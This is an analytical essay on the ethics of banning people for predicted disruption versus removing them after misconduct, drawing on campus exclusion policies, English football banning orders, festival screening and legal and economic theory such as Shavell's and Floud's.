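# Banning People for Predicted Disruption: The Ethics of Preemptive Exclusion and After-the-Fact Removal

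## The difference between banning for a prediction and banning for conduct

Preemptive exclusion means refusing people entry to a place or event because someone predicts they will disrupt it, before they have done so on that occasion. Football clubs, universities, festival organisers, police forces and governments all do it. The main alternative is after-the-fact removal, which means letting people in and then ejecting or banning those who disrupt. A "host" here is whoever controls entry, from the owner of a hall to a state at its border. "Disruption" is conduct that harms or endangers others present, or seriously obstructs them or the event. Holding unpopular opinions does not count. Philosophers, lawyers and criminologists disagree about when a prediction gives a host good enough reason to exclude someone, and about how far removal can serve the same purpose.

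In the United States, the College of Charleston's *Policy on Excluding Individuals from College Property* lets officials bar a person on reasonable suspicion that he or she may pose "a threat or potential threat" to people or property on campus, even if the person has not done anything yet. Boise State University's *Exclusion from Campus* (2013) instead allows exclusion for breaking a law or a university rule, disrupting classes or other university business, interfering with the normal use of a space, or being somewhere without authorisation. An official requesting an exclusion notice must describe what the person did, or where the person was, in enough detail to document it.

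The two approaches overlap a little. Charleston officials may also bar people who have committed crimes such as theft or violence. At Boise State, the board that hears appeals weighs the person's need for access against safety risks and the likelihood of further disruption. So a prediction can lead to a ban in Charleston and can determine whether a ban continues at Boise State.

### When the host acts, and why

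Discussions of bans often fail to separate when a host acts from why. The host can act before or after the person comes in, and can act on what the person has done or on what they might do. All four combinations occur, including bans at the gate for past conduct and ejections based on a prediction.

| | Ground: prediction | Ground: conduct |
|---|---|---|
| **Before entry** | London, 2026: police use bail conditions to keep more than 330 people away from the Notting Hill Carnival | University of Arizona: police bar people from campus for six months to a year for crimes or disruption |
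| **After entry** | Denver, 2005: a man ejects three people from a presidential event, apparently expecting them to disrupt it | California: a state college bars someone whom officials have reasonable cause to believe has wilfully disrupted the campus |

Notting Hill Carnival is a Caribbean street festival held in west London every August. In the weeks before the 2026 event, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Notting Hill Carnival policing operation*, officers charged suspected offenders where they could. Where they could not, they set bail conditions (terms for releasing a suspect while the investigation continues) that banned "those who pose the biggest risk" from attending. These people were suspected of an offence but had not been convicted of it, and the police kept them away from Carnival because of what they might do there.

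Arizona's orders also take effect before the person next arrives on campus, but they are based on past conduct. The University of Arizona Police Department's *Exclusionary Orders* describes them as a response to crimes or disruptive actions, though an officer may also start one "to maintain campus security", a phrase broad enough to cover predicted conduct.

The Spokesman-Review's *Bush critics ejected over bumper sticker* (2005) reports that three people with valid tickets went to hear President George W. Bush talk about Social Security in Denver. A man with an earpiece marched them out almost at once and refused to explain why. Secret Service officials later told one of them, Alex Young, that the man was a Republican volunteer who had noticed the "No More Blood for Oil" sticker on their car. The White House spokesman explained the removal by saying he thought the volunteer had felt they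 were coming to disrupt the event.

All three had in fact planned to disrupt the event by showing the "Stop the Lies" T-shirts they wore under their clothes and shouting the slogan. Young said they dropped the idea once they were inside, before anyone approached them. If so, all three were false positives, people excluded as likely disrupters who would not have disrupted. Someone who knew about the T-shirts would have had decent grounds for predicting a disruption, but the volunteer knew only about the sticker, which was evidence of an opinion. Most false positives leave less evidence, since a person turned away at the door never gets the chance to change their mind inside.

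Two of the three sued and lost. The appeal court dismissed their case because any violation of their rights would not have been clear to the defendants at the time. It did not decide whether the ejection had violated those rights. Judge Holloway dissented in *Weise v. Casper*, stressing that neither plaintiff had done anything objectionable in the building. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, Liptak reported in the New York Times.

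California's campus rules show how close the two grounds can be in law. In 1973, Justice Tobriner, writing for the state's Supreme Court, considered a section of the penal code that lets a college head bar a person on reasonable cause to believe that the person has wilfully disrupted the campus. That is a conduct test, even though it requires only reasonable cause and no conviction. A neighbouring provision, which FindLaw reproduces, lets an official order certain people off campus if they reasonably appear to be doing something likely to interfere with its peaceful activities, or to have entered "for the purpose of" doing so. The purpose test requires no act beyond entering the campus.

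English police can exclude people for their conduct or for a prediction under the same power. Section 35 of the *Anti-social Behaviour, Crime and Policing Act 2014* lets a constable order someone to leave a place where an authorisation is in force and stay away for up to 48 hours. The constable needs reasonable grounds to suspect that the person's behaviour there "has contributed or is likely to contribute" to harassment, alarm, distress, crime or disorder, but doesn't have to choose between the two. *Penalising Presence in Public Space* describes a gradual shift in British exclusion powers over two decades, from targeting prohibited behaviour towards penalising people for simply being there.

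### Bans that follow an earlier incident

Probably the most common kind of ban is based on both conduct and prediction. Suppose a man throws a bottle at a football match in March, and the club bans him for the following season. The club is responding to what he did, but it could have done that with a fine. It keeps him away because it thinks he may do it again.

The conditions that would end a ban early can show how far it responds to past conduct and how far it predicts future disruption. The length of a purely responsive ban should depend on the seriousness of the incident, regardless of whether the person has reformed. A purely predictive ban should end as soon as there is good evidence that the person is now harmless, but it could last for years without that evidence. Charleston's open-ended bans are predictive by this test, because officials can lift them when the barred person shows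 that he or she is no longer a threat. Arizona's fixed terms look more like responses, though a fixed term may also be just a simple way of guessing how long a risk lasts.

English football law requires both past conduct and a prediction for a ban. A football banning order keeps a person away from matches, and it can be a preventive order, which is a court order that restricts someone to prevent future harm and needs no criminal conviction. Under section 14B of the *Football Spectators Act 1989*, the police or the Director of Public Prosecutions apply to a magistrates' court and must prove that the person has at some point caused or contributed to violence or disorder, in any country and not necessarily at football. The court must also be satisfied that there are reasonable grounds to believe that a ban would help to prevent violence or disorder in connection with matches. If both conditions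 are met, the court must make the order.

There are many orders of this mixed kind. The Home Office's *Football-related arrests and banning orders, England and Wales* counted 2,439 football banning orders in force on 1 June 2025. Laura Baumanis, a criminal defence solicitor, gives 2,460 as the latest figure in 2026, the highest since the 2011/12 season. Both totals include orders that courts make after a conviction as well as those under section 14B. Baumanis lists pitch invasion, flares and getting in without a ticket among the offences that can lead to an order, along with serious violence. An order can last up to ten years.

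A newer English power can be used against someone who has not yet behaved anti-socially. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a court may make a "respect order" against an adult who, more likely than not, "has engaged in or threatens to engage in" anti-social behaviour, if it thinks an order just and convenient for preventing such behaviour. Anti-social behaviour includes conduct that is only likely to cause harassment, alarm or distress. Breaking the order is a crime that carries up to two years in prison. Ahead of the planned national start on 26 October 2026, Neighbourhood Watch quoted the crime and policing minister, Sarah Jones, who said that the orders would ban "perpetrators" from the places they blight. That word will presumably be accurate for most people who receive an order, but not for those who have only threatened to behave anti-socially.

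A threat is hard to classify. A host can hold it against someone as conduct, since making a threat is something they did, but it matters almost entirely because of what it suggests they will do next.

### Grounds that a host might give

People can be kept out for reasons other than prediction or conduct. *Exclusion from public space* (von Hirsch and Shearing, 2001) divides the grounds for exclusion into four.

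- Exclusion at will: the host needs no reason, on the theory that an owner may admit or refuse anyone.
- Exclusion of nuisances: the host shuts out people whose behaviour is spoiling the place for others.
- Exclusion by profile: the host shuts out people whose traits or associations correlate with disruption, whatever they themselves have done.
- Exclusion of known offenders: the host shuts out people because of earlier misconduct.

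Excluding nuisances is the plainest form of conduct-based exclusion, because the ground is something the person has done. Profile-based exclusion rests on prediction alone. Excluding known offenders combines past conduct with prediction, as in the bottle-thrower's case. Von Hirsch and Shearing object most strongly to profile-based exclusion, which in their view gives people no chance to show that they would have behaved.

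A venue that excludes people at will is banning them for neither a prediction nor their conduct, as a dispute in New York shows. In 2022 MSG Entertainment, which owns Madison Square Garden and Radio City Music Hall, began barring lawyers whose firms were suing it. The Free Speech Project's *Madison Square Garden's use of facial recognition technology to bar certain lawyers* reports that security staff removed Kelly Conlon, who had taken her daughter's Girl Scout troop to see the Rockettes, after cameras matched her face to an "attorney exclusion list". She was not working on her firm's case against the company. Fortune (2023) reported that another lawyer, who had held New York Knicks season tickets for nearly fifty years, was suing because the company had barred him and nearly sixty colleagues. The company defended the policy as a sensible way to keep its legal adversaries out.

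Judging by these reports, nobody expected the lawyers to misbehave during the show, so excluding them was not a ban for predicted disruption. Exclusions like this raise questions about how far an owner's rights extend, and New York has for years had a law on the subject, originally meant to stop Broadway theatres from turning away critics they disliked. The lawyers' case is an example of a collective ban, in which a host excludes every member of a group regardless of what each has done. Hosts who fear disruption also use collective bans, most often against visiting football supporters.

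Von Hirsch and Shearing also distinguish between excluding people and making access less convenient. If a park keeper locks the nearest gate at dusk, visitors can still walk round to another one, whereas someone on a ban list cannot get in at all. Hosts can use many milder measures, such as identity checks, extra searches, a ban on bringing in alcohol or a seat near the stewards. Some of these single people out as pointedly as exclusion does, but the person can still attend.

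### A festival with 10,000 applicants

Most of these distinctions arose in 2017 at Tomorrowland, a Belgian music festival. According to Vice's *Belgian Police Screen 400,000 Tomorrowland Attendees for Safety Threats*, the federal police checked all 400,000 ticket-holders against their national database and refused 38 of them. (Expatica and The Brussels Times put the number at 37.) The police never said why. Their spokesman said they were looking only for people who could endanger safety at the site, not for bicycle thieves or people known for serious assault. One man who was refused suspected it was because he had stolen a bottle of gin at the previous year's festival to fill a water pistol. Another said his only offence was drink-driving.

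Without the criteria, no outsider could place these refusals in the table, because they might have rested on conduct, a profile or intelligence about a plan. Police reversed two of them after reviewing them. Three more people went to court, and The Brussels Times reported that a judge found a violation of their fundamental rights and let them in for the second weekend if they went through an extra security check at the entrance.

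Suppose that 10,000 people apply for tickets to a weekend music festival. The organiser has each applicant's name, age and address, a log of last year's incidents, and any information the local police choose to provide. A small share of the applicants would disrupt the festival if admitted, and the organiser can only estimate how many.

Stewards threw one applicant out of the festival last summer for hurling bottles, so refusing him would rest partly on conduct and partly on prediction. Another applicant has a clean record, and the only reason to refuse her is that she has applied with friends, several of whom fought at a different festival in the spring. A third has written online that he will storm the main stage on Saturday night, which may be a plan or a joke. A fourth is a solicitor who is suing the organiser over an unpaid bill. The organiser would love to refuse her but has no reason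 to think she would be disruptive. The organiser knows almost nothing about thousands of other applicants, except that some are of an age, or come from a town, that appeared often in last year's incident log.

The organiser can refuse any of them, admit them on conditions, or admit them and rely on stewards to remove anyone who causes trouble. The organiser has to reply before the gates open.

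## Removing people after they disrupt, and where that fails

Suppose the festival organiser admits everyone, including the man who wrote online that he would storm the main stage. After-the-fact removal then has six parts: a rule, a threatened penalty, an observed breach, proof, a proportionate penalty, and a right to come back.

People need to know a rule to follow it, so before the gates open the organiser announces that anyone who climbs on the stage or throws things must leave and can't buy a ticket next year. The announcement tells the other ticket-holders what they don't have to put up with and what to report. The threatened penalty gives the man a reason to stay off the stage. The threat is also the only step that can prevent a first incident, and when it works, nobody has to be ejected.

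Waiting until a steward sees someone break a rule protects people who merely look like trouble, such as a woman whose friends fought at another festival. Requiring proof also protects people from mistakes. A steward who has just pulled a man off the stage can eject him on little more than what she saw, but before banning him for next year, the organiser has time to check the video and hear his side. Accurate removals also benefit the rest of the crowd, because if stewards often eject the wrong person, people can no longer avoid removal by behaving well.

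A proportionate ban limits what the banned person loses, and it also leaves room for a heavier penalty to deter others from doing something worse. If throwing a plastic cup and throwing a glass bottle both earn a lifetime ban, the ban gives someone who has decided to throw something no reason to choose the cup. Economists call this marginal deterrence, and Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School models it formally in *A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts*. His result assumes that the chance of getting caught is the same for each act, which roughly fits stewards who watch for all kinds of misconduct at once. It fails where each kind of act has its own enforcers. In that case, Shavell concludes in *Specific Versus General Enforcement of Law* (1991), extreme sanctions for every act are best under a wide range of assumptions.

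The man can buy a ticket like anyone else once the ban ends, so he has a reason to behave in the meantime. The others at the festival bear the risk that he does it again. In return, the organiser still has something to threaten him with, which would not be true after a lifetime ban.

Football banning orders in England and Wales always have an end date, but they leave courts little room to match the length to the offence. According to the Home Office, an order lasts at least three years and at most five, or at most ten if the court also imposes a custodial sentence. In April 2026 The FA's *First Football Banning Orders issued for tailgating offences* (2026) announced three-year orders against two people for getting into Wembley Stadium without a valid ticket. Someone who fights but avoids prison can be banned for at most two years longer. Baumanis complains that the authorities now treat fleeting,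 non-violent behaviour with a seriousness that risks losing all proportion. As a defence solicitor she has an interest in saying so, but the three-year minimum supports her.

### Where removal fails

When the threat of removal fails to deter someone, removal comes too late for the first person he hurts. Ejecting a man who hits a woman with a bottle on Friday night protects her only from another bottle he might throw that weekend, and it prevents nothing if he would never have thrown a second. She bears the harm of a system that benefits thousands of others by turning nobody away in advance. The organiser can refund her ticket or replace a broken phone, but can't restore her sight if the bottle blinds her. The case for waiting therefore gets weaker as the likely harm gets worse and more permanent.

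Removing people after they disrupt sometimes fails because nobody can identify them. In early August 2026, IBTimes UK's *Police Release Images of Men Wanted Over Assaults and Disorder* (2026) reported that the Metropolitan Police had made 29 arrests over Arsenal's victory parade and was still asking the public to help identify suspects. A street parade has no tickets, so the police have no names to match to faces, and no organiser can threaten to refuse someone a place next year. A festival with named tickets is better able to identify people and to make that threat.

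Other people don't mind the penalty. A festival-goer ejected on Friday afternoon misses the whole weekend, but one ejected at eleven on Sunday night misses almost nothing. A ban for next year matters only to someone who wants to come back, and a very drunk person may not be thinking about next year.

Large numbers also weaken the threat of removal, because people in a big crowd can see that they are unlikely to be ejected. Toy recounts in *White lines and harsh fines* that thousands of people without tickets forced their way into Wembley for the final of the European Championship in July 2021. If stewards could eject fifty people an hour, each person would have an even chance of being ejected within the hour if a hundred rushed the gate, but only a one in a hundred chance if five thousand did.

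### Shavell on when to intervene

Shavell's work on law enforcement puts most of these failures into one framework. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared making people pay for accidents afterwards with regulating their behaviour beforehand, and named four things that decide between them:

- whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk
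- whether those who cause harm could pay for it in full
- whether they might escape being sued
- what each method costs to run

Shavell's *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (1993) extended the comparison to criminal law, injunctions and taxes, and sorted them by the type of sanction, when someone intervenes, and who intervenes.

In a later restatement in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, Shavell (2003) distinguishes three times when the state can intervene. It can intervene before an act, such as by fencing a reservoir to prevent pollution. It can intervene after the act whether or not harm follows, such as by punishing someone who shoots at a person and misses. Or it can intervene after harm, such as when a court awards damages. For a festival, these correspond to refusing a ticket, ejecting someone for throwing a bottle that hits nobody, and banning someone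 for injuring a person.

The aim in Shavell's model is to maximise the benefits people get from their acts, minus the harm and the cost of enforcement. Three factors then determine the best moment. (The two 1984 factors about payment and escaping suit become one, the effectiveness of sanctions.)

*Information.* The less the authorities know about an act compared with the person doing it, the better it is for them to wait until after the act to respond. If they can't tell whether someone carrying a gun will threaten anybody with it, it may be best to let people carry guns and punish those who brandish them. If the authorities know more, they should act beforehand. A regulator who knows that an insecticide causes cancer should step in before farmers use it.

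Penalties work poorly on people who are hard to catch or have little to lose. Fencing a reservoir makes sense, for example, because polluters are hard to catch.

Prevention can have a lower or higher administrative cost than enforcement after the fact. Fencing off a site is cheaper than surrounding it with police officers to catch trespassers, but punishing bad drivers is cheaper than preventing bad driving, which would take an officer in every car.

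Shavell also gives an example showing why the state should often punish the act instead of the harm. Someone can gain 50 from an act that has a one-in-ten chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 100, so the act is undesirable. If he is penalised only when harm occurs, he must have at least 500 to lose before the penalty deters him, because he has only a one-in-ten chance of losing it. If he is always penalised for the act, the penalty can deter him even if he has only 50 to lose. This matters a good deal to festival organisers, who have few large penalties available. Stewards who eject everyone who throws a bottle, including those who miss, can deter throwers with a modest penalty, and they often act before anyone is hurt.

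For ordinary festival trouble, then, Shavell's factors mostly favour removal. Applicants know far more than the organiser about how they will behave, most would hate to lose the weekend, and the organiser has to pay stewards anyway. Advance checks may find very few people to refuse. At Tomorrowland, the Belgian police turned away about one ticket-holder in 10,500. The man who threatened to storm the stage is a harder case, because he has given the organiser information it lacks about the others. Even so, talking to him or putting a steward near him would cost little.

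Removing people after they disrupt fails against terrorist attacks. An attacker who expects to die, or accepts life in prison, has no reason to care about ejection or a ban. Because sanctions have almost no effect and the harm is irreversible, the authorities need to act before the attack.

This doesn't mean organisers should refuse particular people. Shavell's fence keeps everybody out of the reservoir without anyone being accused. Bag searches and vehicle barriers at a festival also apply to everyone, though people can still get in. To refuse a named person, the organiser needs information about that person, so the information factor matters again. If the police have good evidence that someone is planning an attack, every factor favours stopping him beforehand, but they can probably also arrest him, since preparing an act of terrorism is a crime in England.

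A host can combine preventive measures with removal afterward. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, argues that using regulation and liability together is generally better than using either alone. Regulators know too little about the risks, and liability deters less when people escape suit or can't pay, so each makes up for some of the other's weakness. A festival takes roughly this approach when it searches everyone's bags and ejects people who fight.

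### What someone has to lose

A host that refuses people because it predicts they will disrupt weakens its threat to ban those who do. Suppose that next year's ticket is worth £300 to one applicant, and that stewards catch 40 per cent of those who storm the stage. If anyone caught loses next year's ticket, storming the stage loses her £120 on average, and she won't do it for a thrill worth £50.

Now suppose the organiser starts refusing people from certain towns, and she reckons there is a 75 per cent chance that it will refuse her next year however she behaves. Storming the stage can lose her the ticket only in the other 25 per cent of cases, so her average loss falls to £30, which is less than the thrill is worth to her. In general, if the ticket is worth *V*, the chance of getting caught is *p* and the chance of refusal regardless of conduct is *q*, her average loss from misbehaving is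 (1 − *q*) × *p* × *V*. When *q* reaches 1, that loss is zero and the threat of a ban cannot deter her.

She still has other reasons to behave, including keeping this weekend's ticket, the criminal law and ordinary decency. An organiser who refuses her next year at least keeps her away from that year's stage. The drawback is the effect on how she behaves elsewhere and beforehand.

The size of this effect depends on what the prediction uses. If the organiser predicts from a person's own record, a clean record gets her a ticket, so she still has an incentive to behave well. If the organiser uses her friends' records, she has a reason to drop her friends, which may or may not be a good thing. If nobody knows the criteria, as at Tomorrowland, she can't respond to them. Von Hirsch and Shearing's objection to profile-based exclusion is moral and would hold even if nobody's behaviour changed.

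Some evidence points to a related effect in crowds, though it works through resentment more than calculation. *Football Banning Orders, Proportionality, and Public Order Policing* (Stott and Pearson, 2006) describes a peaceful demonstration against Britain's poll tax where police expected trouble and, after a sit-down protest, used horses and batons to disperse the crowd. Many demonstrators thought this was illegitimate and came to feel justified in confronting the police.

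They also cite observations by the Police Academy of the Netherlands at Euro 2000, the European Championship held in Belgium and the Netherlands. Where the security forces had rated the risk as low, there was about twice as much disorder under heavy policing as under light policing. Where they had rated it as high, there was no significant difference between the two. The police may have known something on the day that the ratings left out, so the comparison doesn't prove that heavy policing caused the extra disorder.

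### Whether football bans reduce disorder

English football offers the best-documented test of banning people after they misbehave. Most football banning orders follow a conviction. Hopkins and Hamilton-Smith (2014), in *Football banning orders*, found that only about 13 per cent came through section 14B, which requires no conviction. They concluded that evidence of the orders' efficacy "remains patchy", although in 2013 Home Office minister Damian Green had told Parliament that they were the "highly effective cornerstone" of the government's strategy.

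The most striking figures in favour of football banning orders come from tournaments abroad. Police arrested 965 England supporters at Euro 2000 and only 53 at Euro 2004. In between, Parliament introduced section 14B, and the number of banning orders in force rose from 687 in the 2001/02 season to 2,596 in 2003/04.

Stott and Pearson doubt that the orders made the difference. Police had previously identified only 30 of the 965 as hooligans, so even banning every known hooligan would have left the other 935 free to travel. Only one of the 965 was charged, which suggests that the total reflects mass arrests as much as rioting. Stott and Pearson give most of the credit for 2004 to the Portuguese police, who had taken advice based on crowd psychology. Stott helped develop that research, so he is not a neutral judge of it, but the figure of 30 is hard to dismiss.

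Recent domestic figures are mixed. The Home Office reported that between the 2023/24 and 2024/25 seasons, banning orders in force rose by 12 per cent and arrests at matches in England and Wales fell by 11 per cent, to 1,932. But the number of matches with reported incidents rose by 18 per cent, to 1,583. During the 2023/24 season, officers changed how they logged incidents and may have under-recorded some types, so the rise is hard to interpret.

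Lowerson, in *Football spectatorship*, finds significant issues with the reliability of the Home Office arrest data. Possession of Class A drugs only began to count as a football-related offence in November 2022, and by 2024/25 it accounted for 19 per cent of arrests.

Brunskill (2026) reports in *Almost 1-in-5 "football arrests" are watching on TV, not at the match* that the first figures released for 2025/26 showed arrests down by 2 per cent, to about four per 100,000 people attending. An update in November raised the total to 2,025 by adding, among others, 357 people arrested in the UK after watching the World Cup on television. Brunskill writes for the Football Supporters' Association, which campaigns for fans, but it is fair to object that a fight in a beer garden is weak evidence about stadiums.

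Over a longer period, arrests don't closely follow the number of orders in force. More than 3,000 orders were in force in most seasons from 2004/05 to 2010/11. Throughout the seasons from 2014/15 to 2018/19, fewer orders were in force than in 2025, yet arrests fell by 26 per cent, from 1,873 to 1,381. Arrests then rose to 2,198 in 2021/22, when crowds returned after the pandemic.

Even if banning orders worked well, these totals would barely show it. Orders in force rose by 267 between the 2023/24 and 2024/25 seasons. If each extra order prevented one arrest every ten seasons, which would be a large effect, the increase would explain about 27 of the 235 fewer arrests. Ordinary year-to-year variation could easily hide an effect of that size. A violent season can also increase the number of orders, because it leads to more convictions. The Home Office can't match orders to particular arrests,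 because the time between them varies.

A better study would follow people who received orders and similar people who narrowly avoided them, and compare what both groups did inside and outside football grounds. It would also have to account for age, since 64 per cent of orders are against people aged 18 to 34, many of whom would probably calm down anyway. The Scottish Government's *An Evaluation of Football Banning Orders in Scotland* is weaker evidence. It reports that a focus group thought banning orders were very effective, both for the people banned and for others who feared a ban.

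The orders surely keep known offenders away. According to Sky Sports' *World Cup 2026* (2026), more than 2,300 people with orders had to surrender their passports before the 2026 World Cup. Police made 19 arrests of supporters from England and Wales at the tournament. It is reasonable to think that a few of the 2,300 would have added to that number, but nobody knows how many, and a trip to North America costs enough to put off many troublemakers even without an order.

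### Shared ban lists

A football banning order bars a person from every regulated match in the UK, even if they offended at only one ground. Clubs and venues can do something similar by sharing lists of people they have banned. German clubs use stadium bans that apply nationwide. *Justitsministeren fortsætter kampen mod hooligans* (Erfurth, 2026) reports that Denmark's justice minister, Nicolai Wammen, wants clubs to have more information about troublemakers.

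Sharing ban lists makes removal more effective in two ways. A man ejected from one festival can be kept out of another the next weekend, before he throws bottles at anyone there. Sharing also raises the penalty without any festival having to be harsher, because someone who goes to ten festivals a year risks losing access to all ten instead of one.

The same multiplication makes it hard to keep penalties proportionate. An organiser who thinks a thrown cup deserves a one-year ban from its own festival may, by adding a name to a shared list, ban that person from ten. The penalty then depends on how many hosts have joined the list, not on what the person did. Mistakes multiply too, so a steward who writes down the wrong name causes ten wrongful refusals. And once every venue has refused someone, the threat of another ban can't deter him from causing trouble in the street outside.

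For the other nine festivals, refusing him is preemptive exclusion, because it relies on a prediction from what he did elsewhere. That prediction is usually better than one based on age or home town, but its quality depends on what the list records. Stott and Pearson point out that English grounds typically eject people for non-violent breaches of the rules, such as persistent standing, smoking, or sitting in the wrong section. A list that records only "ejected" doesn't distinguish a man who wouldn't sit down from one who broke someone's jaw. If the entry gives the conduct, the date and the evidence, each host can decide whether they justify refusing him. The entry can also expire when the original ban does.

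## The case for refusing entry in advance

Removal comes too late to protect the first person hurt, so a host can protect that person only by acting on a prediction. Refusing someone entry on that basis needs a justification, and defenders of preemptive exclusion offer three: the host is free to choose its guests, it owes protection to the people inside, and some people have lost their claim to enter. Each could hold even if the other two failed, and they justify excluding different people.

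### The freedom to choose guests

The argument from ownership is the shortest:

1. Whoever controls a place may decide who comes in, and owes nobody a reason.
2. A host that may refuse people for no reason may also refuse them for a weak one.
3. So a host may refuse people because it predicts that they will disrupt, even if the prediction is poor.

The case for refusing entry in advance is strongest in a private home. A woman giving a birthday party can choose not to invite a cousin because she thinks he'll get drunk and start a row. She may be unfair to him, but he has no right to come. Her home is where she gets away from other people, and he misses only one party.

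People join a club partly for the company, so a members' club has a good claim to turn down an applicant on a hunch. It has less freedom to expel existing members, because their membership is a contract and the club has to follow its own rules. English discrimination law also applies to clubs with 25 or more members.

Pubs invite everybody, but English law leaves them almost as free. The law firm Kingsley Napley, which acted for the pub chain Wetherspoon in a case about a local banning scheme, summarised the judgment as giving each licensee "an unrestricted right to exclude anyone". That includes people whom other licensees have found to be trouble-makers. ("Unrestricted" goes too far, since discrimination law applies to pubs too.)

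The hardest case for the argument is a shopping centre that has replaced part of a town. According to the judgment in *CIN Properties Ltd v Rawlins and others* (Estates Gazette, 1995), the centre in Wellingborough, Northamptonshire, stood where two streets had been. The council leased it to CIN Properties for 125 years and required the company to let pedestrians in from 7 am to 11 pm every day. In April 1991 the company wrote to a group of young men, accusing them of causing a nuisance and withdrawing any permission they had to enter. When they kept coming, the company sued.

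The trial judge decided that the public had a right to use the malls as long as they behaved reasonably, and that the company would need a good reason to get an injunction against a particular person. The Court of Appeal disagreed. Lord Justice Balcombe found that neither the council nor the company had ever promised the public a permanent right of access. The council could have made the malls public walkways by agreement under the Highways Act but had not. The company could therefore ban the young men without proving any nuisance, subject only to their claim of race discrimination.

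Balcombe declined to follow two North American opinions that would have helped the people excluded. The Supreme Court of New Jersey had held that owners who open their premises to the public may not exclude people unreasonably. Chief Justice Laskin of Canada, dissenting in a case about picketing, had described shoppers as "privileged visitors whose privilege is revocable only upon misbehaviour". Under Laskin's rule, a shopping centre could not ban someone on a prediction alone.

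People in a public square are not guests, so the police or the council need a legal power to send someone away, such as the 48-hour dispersal power in section 35. Constitutional rights may limit that power further.

The main weakness in the argument is that the reasons for letting a woman choose her party guests don't apply to CIN Properties. The company had no privacy to protect and invited the whole town in. A person it banned also lost much more than someone turned away from a party, because the company's property included much of the town centre. And a right to refuse doesn't make every refusal fair, so the woman's cousin can accept that it is her house and still resent what she thinks of him.

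A defender of owners can reply that owners pay for trouble through damage, insurance and lost customers, and that some would open to fewer people if they had to justify every refusal in court. This argument is reasonable for a pub with another pub next door, but much weaker for the only shopping centre in town or a group of venues that share a ban list. A festival falls somewhere in between, but the argument at least supports the organiser's right to refuse entry to a solicitor who is suing the organiser.

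### What the host owes the people inside

The second argument applies even to hosts that have no right to choose their guests:

1. If the host admits a likely disrupter, the other people inside bear a risk of harm.
2. If the host refuses him, he bears the risk of missing the event for nothing, since he might have behaved.
3. One side has to bear a risk, and it is fairer to put it on the person who creates the danger than on bystanders.
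4. So the host may refuse him.

Floud and Young (1981), in *Dangerousness and Criminal Justice*, made the best-known case for redistributing risk like this. Their report, for a working party of the Howard League for Penal Reform, a British charity, considered whether courts should imprison dangerous offenders for longer to protect the public. They knew that predictions of dangerousness have a high margin of error, and that this makes protective confinement more unjust.

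*Dangerousness Debate After the Floud Report* (Bottoms and Brownsword, 1982) lists the four conditions under which the report would shift the risk to the offender: he threatens grave harm, he is at fault, he has caused or risked grave harm before, and there is no less restrictive way of dealing with him. *Dangerousness and Criminal Justice* (Floud, 1982), an article with the same title as the report, defines grave harm as death, serious injury, serious sexual assault, severe or prolonged pain or mental stress, loss of property that causes severe personal hardship, and serious damage to public health or the security of the state. Almost nothing that happens at a festival is on that list. But refusing someone a ticket is far less severe than adding years to a prison sentence, so it should need less justification.

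Bottoms and Brownsword tested Floud's conditions on quarantine. A woman with a dangerous infection threatens grave harm, but she isn't at fault and may never have infected anyone. Under Floud's conditions she would remain free, though most people think health authorities may isolate her. So either fault matters less than the argument claims, or the principle isn't general. Floud also held that people have a right to be presumed free of harmful intentions, which is similar to the presumption of harmlessness. The infected woman keeps that right, since she intends no harm. According to Bottoms and Brownsword, Floud could avoid a contradiction only by limiting the redistribution of risk to preventive sentencing.

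One test, based on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's theory of rights, holds that only a competing right can defeat a person's right. Under this test, a court should not extend an offender's prison sentence to protect the public, because he is certain to lose his freedom while the threat to public safety is only possible. This is a strong objection to longer sentences but a weak one to refusing festival tickets, because attending a festival is not a right on a par with liberty. If a man had a 90 per cent chance of breaking someone's jaw, few people would insist on admitting him because his loss was certain and the injury only probable.

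Equality is a more serious problem, at least when the host is the state. Eaton (2003), in *The Justification and Limitation of the State's Power to Incapacitate 'Dangerous' Offenders*, argues that a state that favours some citizens' liberty over others' risks undermining its claim to treat everyone equally. A private host doesn't make that claim. Walen (2013), in a review that shares its title with the essay collection *Prevention and the Limits of the Criminal Law*, quotes in full a case about this by the legal philosopher Victor Tadros. On a cold winter night, a man known to be racist, violent and lacking in self-restraint knocks at a hostel for vulnerable people, most of whom are black. Jane, who decides who comes in, has good reason to think he may attack one of them, and it would be very hard to stop him. If she turns him away, he may become seriously ill from the cold.

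Tadros thinks Jane may refuse him, and I suspect most readers will agree, even though he stands to lose much more than a festival-goer would.

Walen replies that Jane has a special duty to the people in the hostel and no equally strong duty to the man outside, whereas a state owes as much concern to the people it detains as to the people it protects. That makes the argument stronger for hostels and festivals than for police forces, since the officers who kept people away from Notting Hill Carnival also had a duty to those people.

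A festival organiser's position also differs slightly from Jane's. The organiser owes applicants very little before tickets go on sale, but once someone has bought one, it has promised her a weekend too, and can no longer give her interests less weight than everyone else's.

Bottoms and Brownsword also object to the report's claim that fear turns a risk into a danger from which citizens have a right to protection. They think this could justify mass detention based on irrational fear. Hosts face the same temptation on a smaller scale, since nervous customers may want them to turn away people who merely look frightening.

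### People who have made themselves liable

Walen has two further doubts about the hostel. The man's violent past makes the case too easy, and it would be much less clear that Jane could refuse him if he had racist and violent views but had never acted on them. If his past is what justifies the refusal, then perhaps he has forfeited a protection that other people still have. This leads to a third argument, based on self-defence:

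1. Someone who culpably attacks another person loses the right not to be stopped by force.
2. Someone who has culpably begun a course of wrongdoing is in a similar position, even before the harm is close.
3. So others may restrain that person as far as they need to in order to stop it.

*Beyond Crime and Commitment* (Ferzan, 2011) develops this argument to fill a gap in American law. The state can punish responsible people for crimes and confine the mentally ill, but it can't substantially restrict dangerous, responsible people who haven't yet committed a crime. Legislatures have responded by criminalising ever earlier steps, many of which deserve little or no punishment. Ferzan would instead let the state stop a person who has begun a course of criminal conduct, without claiming that the person already deserves prison. *Danger*, by Alexander and Ferzan, extends the idea to preventive restrictions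 on liberty in general.

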